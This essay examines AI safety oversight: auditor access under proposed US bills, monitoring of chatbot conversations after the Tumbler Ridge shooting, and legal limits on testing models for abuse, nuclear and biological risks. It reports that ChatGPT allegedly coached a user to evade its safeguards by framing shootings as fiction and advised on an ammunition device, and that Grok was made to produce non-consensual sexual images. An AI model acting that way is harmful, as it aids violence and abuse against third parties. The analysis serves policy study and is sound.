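The access rules are most explicit in the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which its co-sponsor Lori Trahan has since revised. A large developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it was following its published safety framework. The auditor would get timely access to all materials, records, staff and systems "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but the developer could require the auditor to read documents on its premises and could restrict copying and note-taking. Each violation could cost up to $1 million per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

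The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July text, puts their number at roughly five. The verifier would judge whether the safety framework was good enough, whereas the auditor would only check whether the company had followed it. Security rules for verifiers would have to be "narrowly tailored", and the verifier's report would have to describe any material limit on its access, so a company could still withhold something, but the regulator would find out. The bill doesn't say whether model weights are "reasonably necessary", so companies and verifiers would have to argue about that. The answer depends partly on experiments comparing what auditors find with different levels of access.

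The July text is unclear about the government's access. One clause gives the regulator only a redacted copy of the annual audit report, but another seems to require the developer to send the regulator an unredacted copy of anything the developer publishes with redactions.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its government evaluators would test models before the developer used them internally as well as before release. The draft would also let CAISI require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. The public can't see a model that a company uses only internally, so someone with access inside the company would have to check those limits. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

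Its prospects are uncertain. It is the only one of the three with a formal Republican backer, a single representative. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws and bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had passed. Some access may come without an act of Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

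### Four levels of assurance

A right of access doesn't determine how much an auditor can conclude. Brundage and colleagues propose stating how much confidence every audit supports, using four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and also examine the organisation, including its security, its decisions and the models it uses internally.

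Level 1 is the best current practice, and the proposal recommends it as a baseline for all developers near the frontier. Level 2 requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach it soon. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

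For level 2 and above, auditors might need a model's internals, records of how the company trained it and allocated computing power, and interviews with staff. Only a few members of the audit team could see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Audits would also expire, since later changes to the model could make them misleading. Brundage and colleagues therefore want automated monitoring and a fresh review after a major release or incident.

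The proposal relies less on legal compulsion than the three bills do. It would encourage audits through government purchasing and insurance, and would create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. Several contributors work for organisations that test models, such as Apollo Research and METR, and would probably gain work from the proposal, which is a reason to check their case for deep access against independent evidence. But they also admit that auditors can't yet deliver the two highest levels, which they would probably have left out if they were only promoting their services.

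### Trade secrets as property

Companies object that their secrets are property. The Supreme Court agreed in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned safety data that a pesticide maker had to submit before it could sell its products. The government may therefore have to pay compensation if it destroys a trade secret's value by disclosing it. But Monsanto could claim compensation only for data it submitted while the law guaranteed confidentiality. When it submitted data without that guarantee, it accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell.

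A more recent case, *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), bears on evaluators who work inside a company. The Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land. It added that health and safety inspections would generally not be takings, because the government may require access as a condition of a permit if the condition relates to the risk.

On these precedents, making confidential inspection a condition of releasing a model looks fairly safe legally. A law that made companies publish their secrets or pass them to rivals would be much more vulnerable. The objection is therefore much stronger against careless disclosure than against inspection itself. A company could still reasonably reply that compensation won't restore a secret once a rival has it.

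### Inspectors who get too close

An inspector who spends years in the same building may come to see things as the company does. Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York placed at Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded colleagues she considered too deferential to Goldman. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012 and denied that her findings were the reason. She sued and lost. Resident inspectors can also miss serious damage. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, down to a lining about a centimetre thick. The damage had built up over years while resident inspectors worked at the plant.

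Regulators can limit the problem by rotating inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally limits an inspector to seven years at one plant. Brundage and colleagues would also make people wait before moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction.

Supporters of access by right disagree about whether private verifiers or officials would be more independent. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that a market of licensed verifiers would attract engineers from AI companies and insurance veterans. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* adds that nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a system safe, so the methods have to develop quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology replies that because there are about five leading developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent.

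With so few developers, a verifier that lost one client might lose a fifth of its market. The July text of the FRONTIER Act forbids developers to make an auditor's payment depend on the results, but they would still choose whom to hire. The Act's licensing rule for verifiers is a better protection. The regulator would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had approved failed to control catastrophic risks adequately, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. A lenient verifier would therefore risk its whole business to please one client. Government evaluators don't depend on the company's fees, though some may hope to work there later because the salaries are so tempting.

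### Access that serves other ends

A government might use safety inspections to investigate crimes, help its military or put pressure on a company it dislikes. American constitutional law gives limited protection against this. In *Burger*, the inspectors were police officers who found evidence for a prosecution, and the majority saw no problem as long as the inspection scheme itself was genuine. The dissenters thought the scheme was a pretext for searching for stolen cars.

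A right to inspect a company could also expose its users, whom the law never meant to inspect, unless Congress excludes their conversations or lets verifiers see only samples without names. A verifier who checks how well the company detects misuse may need to see flagged conversations, and the access clauses in the July FRONTIER text contain no separate rule for those conversations. *Patel* offers users little help, because it protected the hotelier's right to contest a demand for the guest register, not the guests named in it.

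Supporters reply that a government without a proper right of access improvises. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model over a reported vulnerability, it relied on powers not designed for such systems and gave the company no due process, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A statute could specify what officials may look for, who may receive their findings and how a company can object. This reply is only partly convincing, because the government would keep its older powers and would know more when it used them. The statute would need to explicitly ban the use of inspectors' findings for purposes other than safety oversight and penalize officials who ignore the ban.

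### Many companies' secrets in one place

A regulator or verifier that examines every leading developer would know more about the industry than any single company does, and a thief could get all of that information with one break-in. The danger is greatest if the overseer collects copies of what it examines. A 2025 bill would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

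Access by right doesn't require copies, because an evaluator can work on the company's own machines and take away only conclusions. Arms-control inspectors have other methods for confirming a fact without learning the secret behind it. On-site work reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because evaluators remember what they have seen, and their notes and reports can be valuable even without the weights.

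A right of access to a company also wouldn't cover restricted hazard material, which needs separate permission. If Congress granted that permission to the same few organisations, they would hold dangerous information as well as commercial secrets. If the nuclear specialists stayed in their own agency, as they did when Anthropic and the government tested Claude, no single auditor could see everything.

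## Does reading conversations prevent serious harm?

A regulator with a right of access can find out how a company reads its users' conversations. Whether this reading prevents harm depends on what reviewers can recognise in a chat and on what anyone does about it afterwards. In the best-documented case, reviewers thought the messages serious enough to close the account, but nobody told the police.

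### The account OpenAI closed

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that she also injured about 25 people.

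Over several days in June 2025, she had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account, and human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had banned the account but had not referred it to the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

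About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the messages at the time, and some urged senior managers to call the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended a referral, but that the public relations team overruled them. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes a statement from OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denying that the head of that team was involved or that public relations played any part. No court has yet decided who is right.

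The ban didn't keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. She opened a second account, and OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return missed it. The company discovered the account only after her name became public. Banning her without a referral may have been worse than watching the original account, because reviewers could no longer follow her activity and nobody else was monitoring her.

### What OpenAI changed

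When OpenAI made its decision, its threshold for referral was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The wording has hardly changed since, but the company now applies it more flexibly. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if the company discovered it today.

That judgement is less reassuring than it sounds because OpenAI made it after the killings, when it knew what Van Rootselaar had done. Criteria loose enough to flag Van Rootselaar may also flag many people who would never hurt anyone. According to the letter, work on the new criteria began "several months" earlier, which would be before the shooting. If so, OpenAI had started to doubt its old standard when it could still have reviewed the accounts it had closed under that standard.

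After a meeting in February, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, complained that OpenAI had offered no substantial new safety measures (Bloomberg Law, *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting*, 2026). In March he told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to reassess for possible referral every message the company had flagged in the past year (Osman, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, 2026). By then OpenAI had promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks on how sensitive its filters are. Altman later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

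### Regulators and courts

British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI about its policies and its applications' interactions with Van Rootselaar, but the company didn't comply. The commissioner opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce documents in September, and OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The investigation covers how ChatGPT uses personal data, including whether its answers might influence what people do.

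Families of seven victims sued OpenAI in California in April, and 30 people who were at the school filed further suits in September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had withdrawn from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province is now suing for negligence. OpenAI wants the cases dismissed and says they belong in British Columbia. It argues that they involve the local police, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026).

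On 3 December, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. They are due to become public on 8 December, except for passages about making weapons and explosives. OpenAI had tried to keep them sealed, partly by citing the Stored Communications Act, but the judge found that it had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) also recounts an earlier report in the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction, and advised her on improving an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer.

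If those reports are accurate, a model that refused more firmly could have denied her some help without anyone reading her conversations. Outsiders may also be able to judge from the logs how clear the warning was in June 2025, though they too will be reading with hindsight.

### Would a call to the police have prevented it?

Broader access to her first account would have made no difference, because OpenAI's software had already flagged the messages and its employees had read them. Reading a conversation can protect other people only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI acted only within its own service.

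A referral might not have prevented the killings. The police would have received a report about a teenager's violent scenarios, eight months before the attack and perhaps with no target or date. They might have visited her, looked for guns or involved a doctor, any of which could have changed what happened, though none was certain to. They might also have filed the report and done nothing more. OpenAI's argument about local institutions serves its own interests, but OpenAI is right that preventing an attack would also have depended on them.

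To estimate reliably how much serious harm reading conversations prevents, researchers would have to compare many people whom companies referred with similar people whom they didn't, and count how many in each group later attacked someone. No company has published such a comparison. Threats that led to arrests are easier to find, but it's hard to say what would have happened without the arrests.

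### Two referrals in Florida

A woman who allegedly told Claude she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office faces a second-degree felony charge, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). Her arraignment was set for 2 November, and no outcome has been reported since.

The dispute is over whether she meant it. Anthropic's reviewers evidently thought she might, and the sheriff says he has to take such threats seriously. Her remark that she uses AI like a "diary" suggests that she was venting and expected no reader. A conviction wouldn't settle that, because the offence is making a written threat of a mass shooting or terrorism, whether or not the writer has begun to prepare one. The Florida statute also requires that another person could view the threat. Her lawyer could argue that typing to a chatbot doesn't meet that condition, and prosecutors could reply that Anthropic's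 reviewers did view the threat.

An earlier case in Florida is stronger evidence for referrals. In March 2026 a 25-year-old man began telling ChatGPT about a break-up, and his messages turned into threats to rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office in May. Deputies checked on the woman and learned that he had been harassing her from a series of phone numbers and that she had kept screenshots. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of USA Today's reporting, says he pleaded guilty in August to three felony charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

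Here the police had evidence from outside the chat, and the referral interrupted a crime already under way. Whether it prevented a murder is less clear. The man told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said that he owned none, according to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026). The local deputies also got his messages only in May, though he had apparently written in March that he would kill her by the end of that month.

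A mistaken referral to the police can be dangerous. Al-Sibai raises the possibility that hoaxers will impersonate someone and type threats to get armed police to raid that person's home. Readers quoted in the same article worry about police arriving at a mental-health crisis with guns and little training in calming people down.

### A thousand attackers among a billion users

False alarms are hard to avoid because very few users plan violence. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users in a year and 1,000 of them are planning a serious attack. An excellent filter that flags 90% of the planners and only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 900 planners and about a million harmless people, so roughly one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

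A company can't send a million names to the police. Suppose its reviewers recognise 90% of the planners they see and wrongly refer 1% of the harmless users. The police would then receive reports on 810 planners and about 10,000 other people. If reviewers spent five minutes on each flag, the company would need about 46 full-time reviewers. A large AI company could easily afford that, so the serious objection is that strangers would read a million innocent people's conversations.

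A narrower trigger reduces that number. The filter might ignore general violent talk and flag a target combined with a weapon or a date. Suppose it catches half of the planners but wrongly flags one harmless user in 100,000, and the reviewers are as good as before.

| | Broad filter | Narrow filter |
|---|---|---|
| Planners flagged, out of 1,000 | 900 | 500 |
| Harmless people whose chats a reviewer reads | about 1,000,000 | about 10,000 |
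| Planners referred to the police | 810 | 450 |
| Harmless people referred to the police | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| Share of referrals that are correct | 7% | 82% |

The narrow filter spares about 990,000 people from having their conversations read and 9,900 from a police inquiry, but 360 more planners go unreported. How bad that is depends on how many of the 360 would have attacked and whether the police could have used a list on which 12 out of 13 people were innocent. An overstretched police force might have stopped more attacks with the narrow filter's shorter list.

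These figures are invented, and real ones could easily be worse. If only 100 users were planning an attack, the narrow filter would produce 45 correct referrals and still about 100 wrong ones. The example also assumes that the filter checks each user once a year. If it checked every conversation separately, with the same 0.1% error rate, and each person had 100 conversations a year, it would wrongly flag about 95 million people at least once. Reviewers may also make the same mistakes as the software, because a realistic short story that the filter wrongly flags may mislead a person too.

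OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of over 800 a year. That is closer to the narrow filter's 550 than to the broad filter's 10,810, so the company apparently refers only a small part of what its hundreds of millions of users write. It may still read a great deal. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that has millions of messages to review and cannot keep up.

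Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, criticises leaving companies to regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. Such a requirement might have led OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar. But if the law punished companies for missed threats and not for false alarms, they would move towards the broad filter and leave the police to work out which reports were real threats.

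### Scanning messages for child abuse

The EU has more experience with software that searches private messages. Its temporary exemption for voluntary scanning required companies to report how much they scanned and how often they were wrong. The European Commission published its first assessment in December 2023. Companies had counted in different ways, and many member states couldn't supply complete figures on the victims they had identified or the offenders they had convicted. The Commission concluded that the data were insufficient to determine definitively whether the scanning was proportionate, but that nothing indicated it was disproportionate. A second assessment, in November 2025, did not supply the missing data.

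That conclusion is generous to the scanners, because they would bear the burden of proof under the proportionality test. The Commission couldn't show how many children several years of scanning had protected.

Accuracy depends heavily on what the software is looking for. Matching a file against a list of known abuse images is fairly reliable. Recognising an adult grooming a child requires interpreting a conversation. When the Commission proposed compulsory scanning in 2022, it cited a grooming detector with 88% accuracy, which it took to mean that 12 of every 100 flagged conversations would prove harmless on review. Critics pointed out that such figures came from the tools' own developers. Grooming is also rare among ordinary messages, so the share of false alarms among flagged conversations could be much higher in real use, as in the chatbot example.

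Many of the reports that police receive after companies scan their services describe no crime. Germany's federal police received 205,728 reports through the American clearing house in 2024 and found that 99,375 (48%) described nothing criminal under German law. Irish police received 4,192 reports in 2020 and confirmed abuse material in 852. Another 471 were false alarms, such as pictures of children playing on a beach. These figures don't measure the software's error rate, because they include public posts as well as private messages, and some of the rejected reports concerned material that is illegal elsewhere.

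The German police were still left with more than 106,000 reports of possible crimes, which is a substantial benefit. But an abuse image is evidence of a crime that has already happened, whereas a violent message to a chatbot may reflect only a bad mood. The success of image matching is therefore weak evidence that reviewers can predict a shooting.

### The telephone records that stopped no attack

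The clearest official verdict on mass surveillance concerns the US National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The records contained the numbers, times and durations of calls, but not what anybody said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body whose members could see classified files, reported on the programme in January 2014.

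The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Officials had publicly credited the agency's surveillance with helping in 54 cases, but the phone records had played a part in only 12. In one of the 12, they had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, a taxi driver in San Diego who sent money to a Somali militant group. He wasn't planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. In most of the other cases, the records duplicated what investigators already knew.

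Two of the board's five members opposed its recommendation to end the programme, arguing that a programme can be useful without stopping a plot, for instance by reassuring investigators that a foreign suspect had no contacts in the country. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and replaced it with a narrower system, which cost about $100 million over four years. The board later found that the FBI had received information it didn't already have from this system only twice.

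Defenders of human review can fairly object that a chatbot log may contain the plan itself, whereas a phone record shows only that two people talked. The board's other report of 2014 supports them, finding that a programme that collected the content of messages from selected foreign targets had identified previously unknown terrorists and helped to disrupt plots. That favours reading the messages of people chosen for a reason over collecting everyone's data. Independent investigators with access to the files also found much less in the 54 cases than officials had claimed, which is a reason to be wary of success stories from anyone who runs a surveillance programme.

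### What the companies publish

AI companies' threat reports describe misuse that their staff have found and stopped. *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (Reuters, 2026) describes OpenAI's February 2026 report, which covers accounts linked to romance scams, fake law firms and Chinese law enforcement, as well as a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic banned the accounts and warned the victims.

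Monitoring probably prevents more harm in cases like these than in cases of planned violence. The attackers used the model as a tool, so investigators could watch the offence itself rather than guess at intent, and closing an account took the tool away, at least for a while. Someone planning a shooting can carry on without a chatbot. But the companies choose which cases to publish, and they can't report the ones they missed.

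Transparency figures are less selective but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. These totals include accounts banned for breaking the company's commercial terms or connecting from an unsupported country, so they don't measure how many users were dangerous. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans, and Anthropic reversed 42,000, or about 11% of those appealed. The error rate across all bans could be lower, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal, or higher, if many wrongly banned users opened another account instead.

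Anthropic also sent 15,079 reports of suspected child abuse to the American clearing house. About 84% of them came from matching files against known images, and another 13% came from software that looks for new images. Anthropic gives no figure on the same page for referrals over threats of violence. OpenAI publishes the number of emergency requests it receives from governments, which rose from 10 in the second half of 2025 to 28 in the following six months, but its regular statistics exclude the reports it makes on its own initiative.

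Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced its 200-odd referrals in a post on 30 October without breaking them down. The referrals could mostly concern stalkers, would-be school shooters or people in distress. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), the company has promised a Community Safety Report for 2027.

To show whether reading conversations prevents harm, such a report would have to include how many conversations reviewers opened, what share they dismissed, and what the police found when they followed up. OpenAI may not know what the police found unless they tell it. The hardest figure to obtain is the number of people whom reviewers decided not to report and who later turned out to be dangerous. The public learned that Van Rootselaar was one of them only because she killed eight people.

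## Do safety tests need dangerous or illegal material?

Companies would have less reason to read conversations if their models reliably refused to help with violence and abuse. To find out whether a model refuses, somebody has to ask it for something harmful and judge the reply. The tester may need to know the restricted facts to tell a dangerous answer from one that only sounds right. In other cases the answer itself is illegal, so a tester who finds a flaw also commits a crime.

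The strength of the case for an exception depends on how much testers can learn from lawful substitutes, which differs considerably between abuse images, nuclear weapons and biology.

### Why testing was a crime in Britain

The difficulty in testing whether an image generator will produce images of child abuse is purely legal, since recognising one takes no secret knowledge. The Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make an indecent image of a child, including a computer-generated one that looks like a photograph. A tester who got an image generator to produce such an image would commit this offence, even if they deleted the image at once. Most developers therefore relied on what *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, calls "indirect and imperfect methods".

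The institute adds that making this material was illegal "in all contexts", which slightly overstates the law. The 1978 Act excuses people who can prove that they had to make an image to prevent or investigate a crime. A company might have argued that a safety test qualified, but only as a defendant in a criminal court. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* says more cautiously that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk".

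Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The testers may check whether a system was built or adapted to produce prohibited material, or whether an ordinary system can produce it. An earlier version of the bill covered only child abuse material. *Crime and Policing Bill* (Hanson, 2025), a letter from the Home Office minister responsible, explains that the government widened the power to cover extreme pornography, intimate images of people who had not consented, and advice on grooming. Text matters as well as pictures, because if a chatbot wrote advice on abusing a child, the tester could possess what British law calls a paedophile manual.

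The Act doesn't specify who qualifies. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) cites as examples AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images online. Ministers could also authorise their own officials. AISI expects the number authorised to be small, so independent researchers may well be left out.

The conditions are also unspecified. Ministers may attach them to each authorisation, charge fees to recover costs, and suspend or withdraw permission. They may also make it an offence, punishable by a fine, for testers to break the conditions. The government has promised to consult experts on how to stop images leaking, limit what testers do, and protect the wellbeing of staff who view the results. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but ministers then choose the testers without asking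 Parliament. A company's application is therefore decided by someone outside the company, but there is no separate decision-maker when the Home Office authorises its own staff.

The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make the regulations, which they appeared not to have done by early December. A developer who ran the test now would face much the same legal risk as in 2025.

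The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model adapted to produce abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offence was not yet in force in August. According to the UK Government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), offenders train ordinary models on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation found a web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. The testing defence could let an authorised body keep such a model to study it.

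### Permission without a duty

The argument was over whether to require companies to test, and nobody in Parliament seems to have objected much to letting them. When the government announced the plan, a policy manager at the children's charity NSPCC told the BBC that testing "cannot be optional" (*UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, 2025). In a March 2026 debate, Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, complained that the measure was "permission, not obligation" (transcript in Westminster Brief, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026).

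Kidron's amendment would have required providers to assess whether their services could produce abuse images, report any risk to Ofcom, the communications regulator, within 48 hours, and deal with it within 14 days. Lord Hanson, for the government, replied that this would duplicate the Online Safety Act and create legal uncertainty, and that a separate amendment would bring more chatbots under that Act. Kidron answered that officials had told her the separate amendment covered only chatbots, which left out other generative models. From the opposition benches, Lord Davies of Gower asked what standard the companies' assessments would have to meet and what would happen if they were superficial, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). The UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) shows that the Lords rejected the amendment by 145 votes to 121.

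Kidron was right that permission to test helps only if companies want to know whether their models make abuse images. A developer that never applies for authorisation can truthfully say it has no evidence that its model does. The government could have answered that companies shouldn't have a duty to test directly until testers have a legal defence, because the duty would require them to commit a crime. That is a good reason to create the defence first, but a weaker reason to reject a duty to assess the risk, because a company can begin an assessment with lawful methods.

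Even compulsory testing would miss part of the problem. AISI concedes that checks on a model before release can't fully prevent misuse, particularly when offenders download the model and run it themselves. The developer tests the model it releases, but offenders may be using a version they have since retrained.

### American testers and a proposed safe harbour

American law is more complicated. Federal statutes cover images that are indistinguishable from photographs of real abuse, images altered to show an identifiable child, and obscene drawings or computer images of child abuse. But in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects wholly virtual images that aren't obscene. So whether a tester has broken the law may depend on what the model produces, which the tester can't know in advance.

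One federal defence covers people who possess fewer than three images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police. It applies only to possession, and it suits someone who finds an image by accident, not a company that needs hundreds of attempts to measure how often its safeguards fail.

Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher discussed earlier, and her colleagues have proposed that Congress create a safe harbour for this kind of testing. It would protect testers from liability if they met conditions set in advance. Congress has not enacted one.

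Britain plans to name its testers beforehand, which keeps the group small and lets officials inspect their security. The American idea, a safe harbour, can protect anyone who follows the rules, including researchers whom no company or minister would choose. But an offender caught with abuse images could falsely claim to have been testing a model. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by requiring testers to register before they start and to keep records, although each requirement would make the safe harbour more like the British scheme.

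### Nuclear answers that testers may not hear

The problem in testing for nuclear weapons risks is that testers lack the relevant knowledge, because much of it is classified. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons is Restricted Data unless the US government has declassified it. People often call such information "born secret", because it is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out from public sources. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an explanation of how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional. A chatbot that assembled a weapon design from its training data might produce Restricted Data in the same way, though that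 question seems never to have reached a court.

Grading a model's answers also discloses information. An official who tells a company that its model's description of a weapon is correct has confirmed a secret. For the same reason, the Department of Energy tells staff with clearance not to comment on classified information that appears in public.

The National Nuclear Security Administration judged Claude's answers itself and gave Anthropic only its list of warning signs. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear technology. In August 2025, it reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests, catching about 95% of the dangerous conversations and raising no false alarms.

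Those conversations were invented, and a small test can easily miss rare errors. A classifier that wrongly flags one in every hundred harmless conversations would have about a 13% chance of making no mistakes on a test of 200. When Anthropic tried the actual classifier on real traffic, it flagged some people who were only discussing news from the Middle East, but a further automated check of the context cleared them.

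Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in *Wired* in October 2025 that the agency's failure to extract sensitive nuclear facts wouldn't show that its questions were thorough if the model had never learned any. Anthropic's work is still useful practice for testing stronger models, but a good result for one model can't be assumed to hold for the next.

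Government institutes use the same division of labour. In 2024 the American institute that later became CAISI set up a testing taskforce with the nuclear laboratories, the National Security Agency and other departments. Its British counterpart works with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Someone with clearance can then judge a model's reply even when they are not allowed to explain it to the developer. The test questions also need protection, because a developer that logs them could learn what officials consider important. Officials can avoid this by running the model inside a secure government system, but the developer then has to let a copy leave its building or install it on government-approved servers, which can expose the company's own secrets.

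So the nuclear case supports a limited version of the necessity claim. Someone involved in the test has to know the restricted facts, but the developer doesn't.

### Biology and the use of stand-ins

Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. The law controls dangerous pathogens and some exports of technical information, but much of the worrying knowledge is in published papers. An attack is usually hard because getting an experiment to work takes practical skill, so testers have tried to measure that skill without handling anything dangerous.

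The simplest substitute for dangerous material is an exam. WMDP, published in 2024 by the Center for AI Safety and others, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its makers removed questions they considered too sensitive and asked about neighbouring knowledge instead. A model that fails these questions probably doesn't know the dangerous answers either, but one that passes may or may not know them. The exam was therefore good at clearing weak models, and it becomes less useful as models improve and nearly all of them pass.

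The Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio and others published in 2025, comes closer to measuring practical skill. Its 322 questions are about fixing laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. The result surprised many people, and getting it did not require asking a model for a weapon. But knowing what went wrong in an experiment is only part of being able to carry it out.

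Researchers can also measure how much a model helps people. In a study OpenAI published in January 2024, 100 biology experts and students tried to work out the steps of making a biological threat, half of them with GPT-4 and half with only the internet. Specialists then graded the answers. Experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than those without it, a difference too small to rule out chance. Specialists can grade open-ended answers that an answer key wouldn't cover, but this is slow, and two specialists may disagree about whether a plan would work.

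The most realistic stand-in is harmless laboratory work. Active Site, a research organisation, had 153 novices spend eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps of a dangerous project but use safe materials. Of those who could consult AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the difference could have been due to chance. Much stronger models have come out since, so these results are weak evidence about the risk today. The trial does show that researchers can measure how much AI helps with practical work without anyone handling a dangerous organism.

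None of this proves that the harmless stand-in gives the same results as the dangerous task. The dangerous task may be harder, so the test would overstate the threat, or a model may have learned something specific to it that the stand-in does not test. Checking requires comparing the two at least occasionally, which only a few government laboratories can lawfully do. A reasonable compromise is to use stand-ins for routine tests and make the restricted comparison only when a model does well on them.

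### Where substitutes fail for abuse images

Testers also have lawful substitutes for child sexual abuse images. They can check separately whether a model produces sexual images of adults and whether it produces ordinary pictures of children. A model that does both can probably combine them. Testers can also run the filter that screens users' written requests without connecting it to the image generator, which shows which requests it lets through without producing any images.

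These methods may be enough to catch careless design. Early in 2026, users got xAI's Grok to make sexual images of real people without their consent. An adult tester could have found much of that weakness by uploading a picture of himself and asking Grok to undress him.

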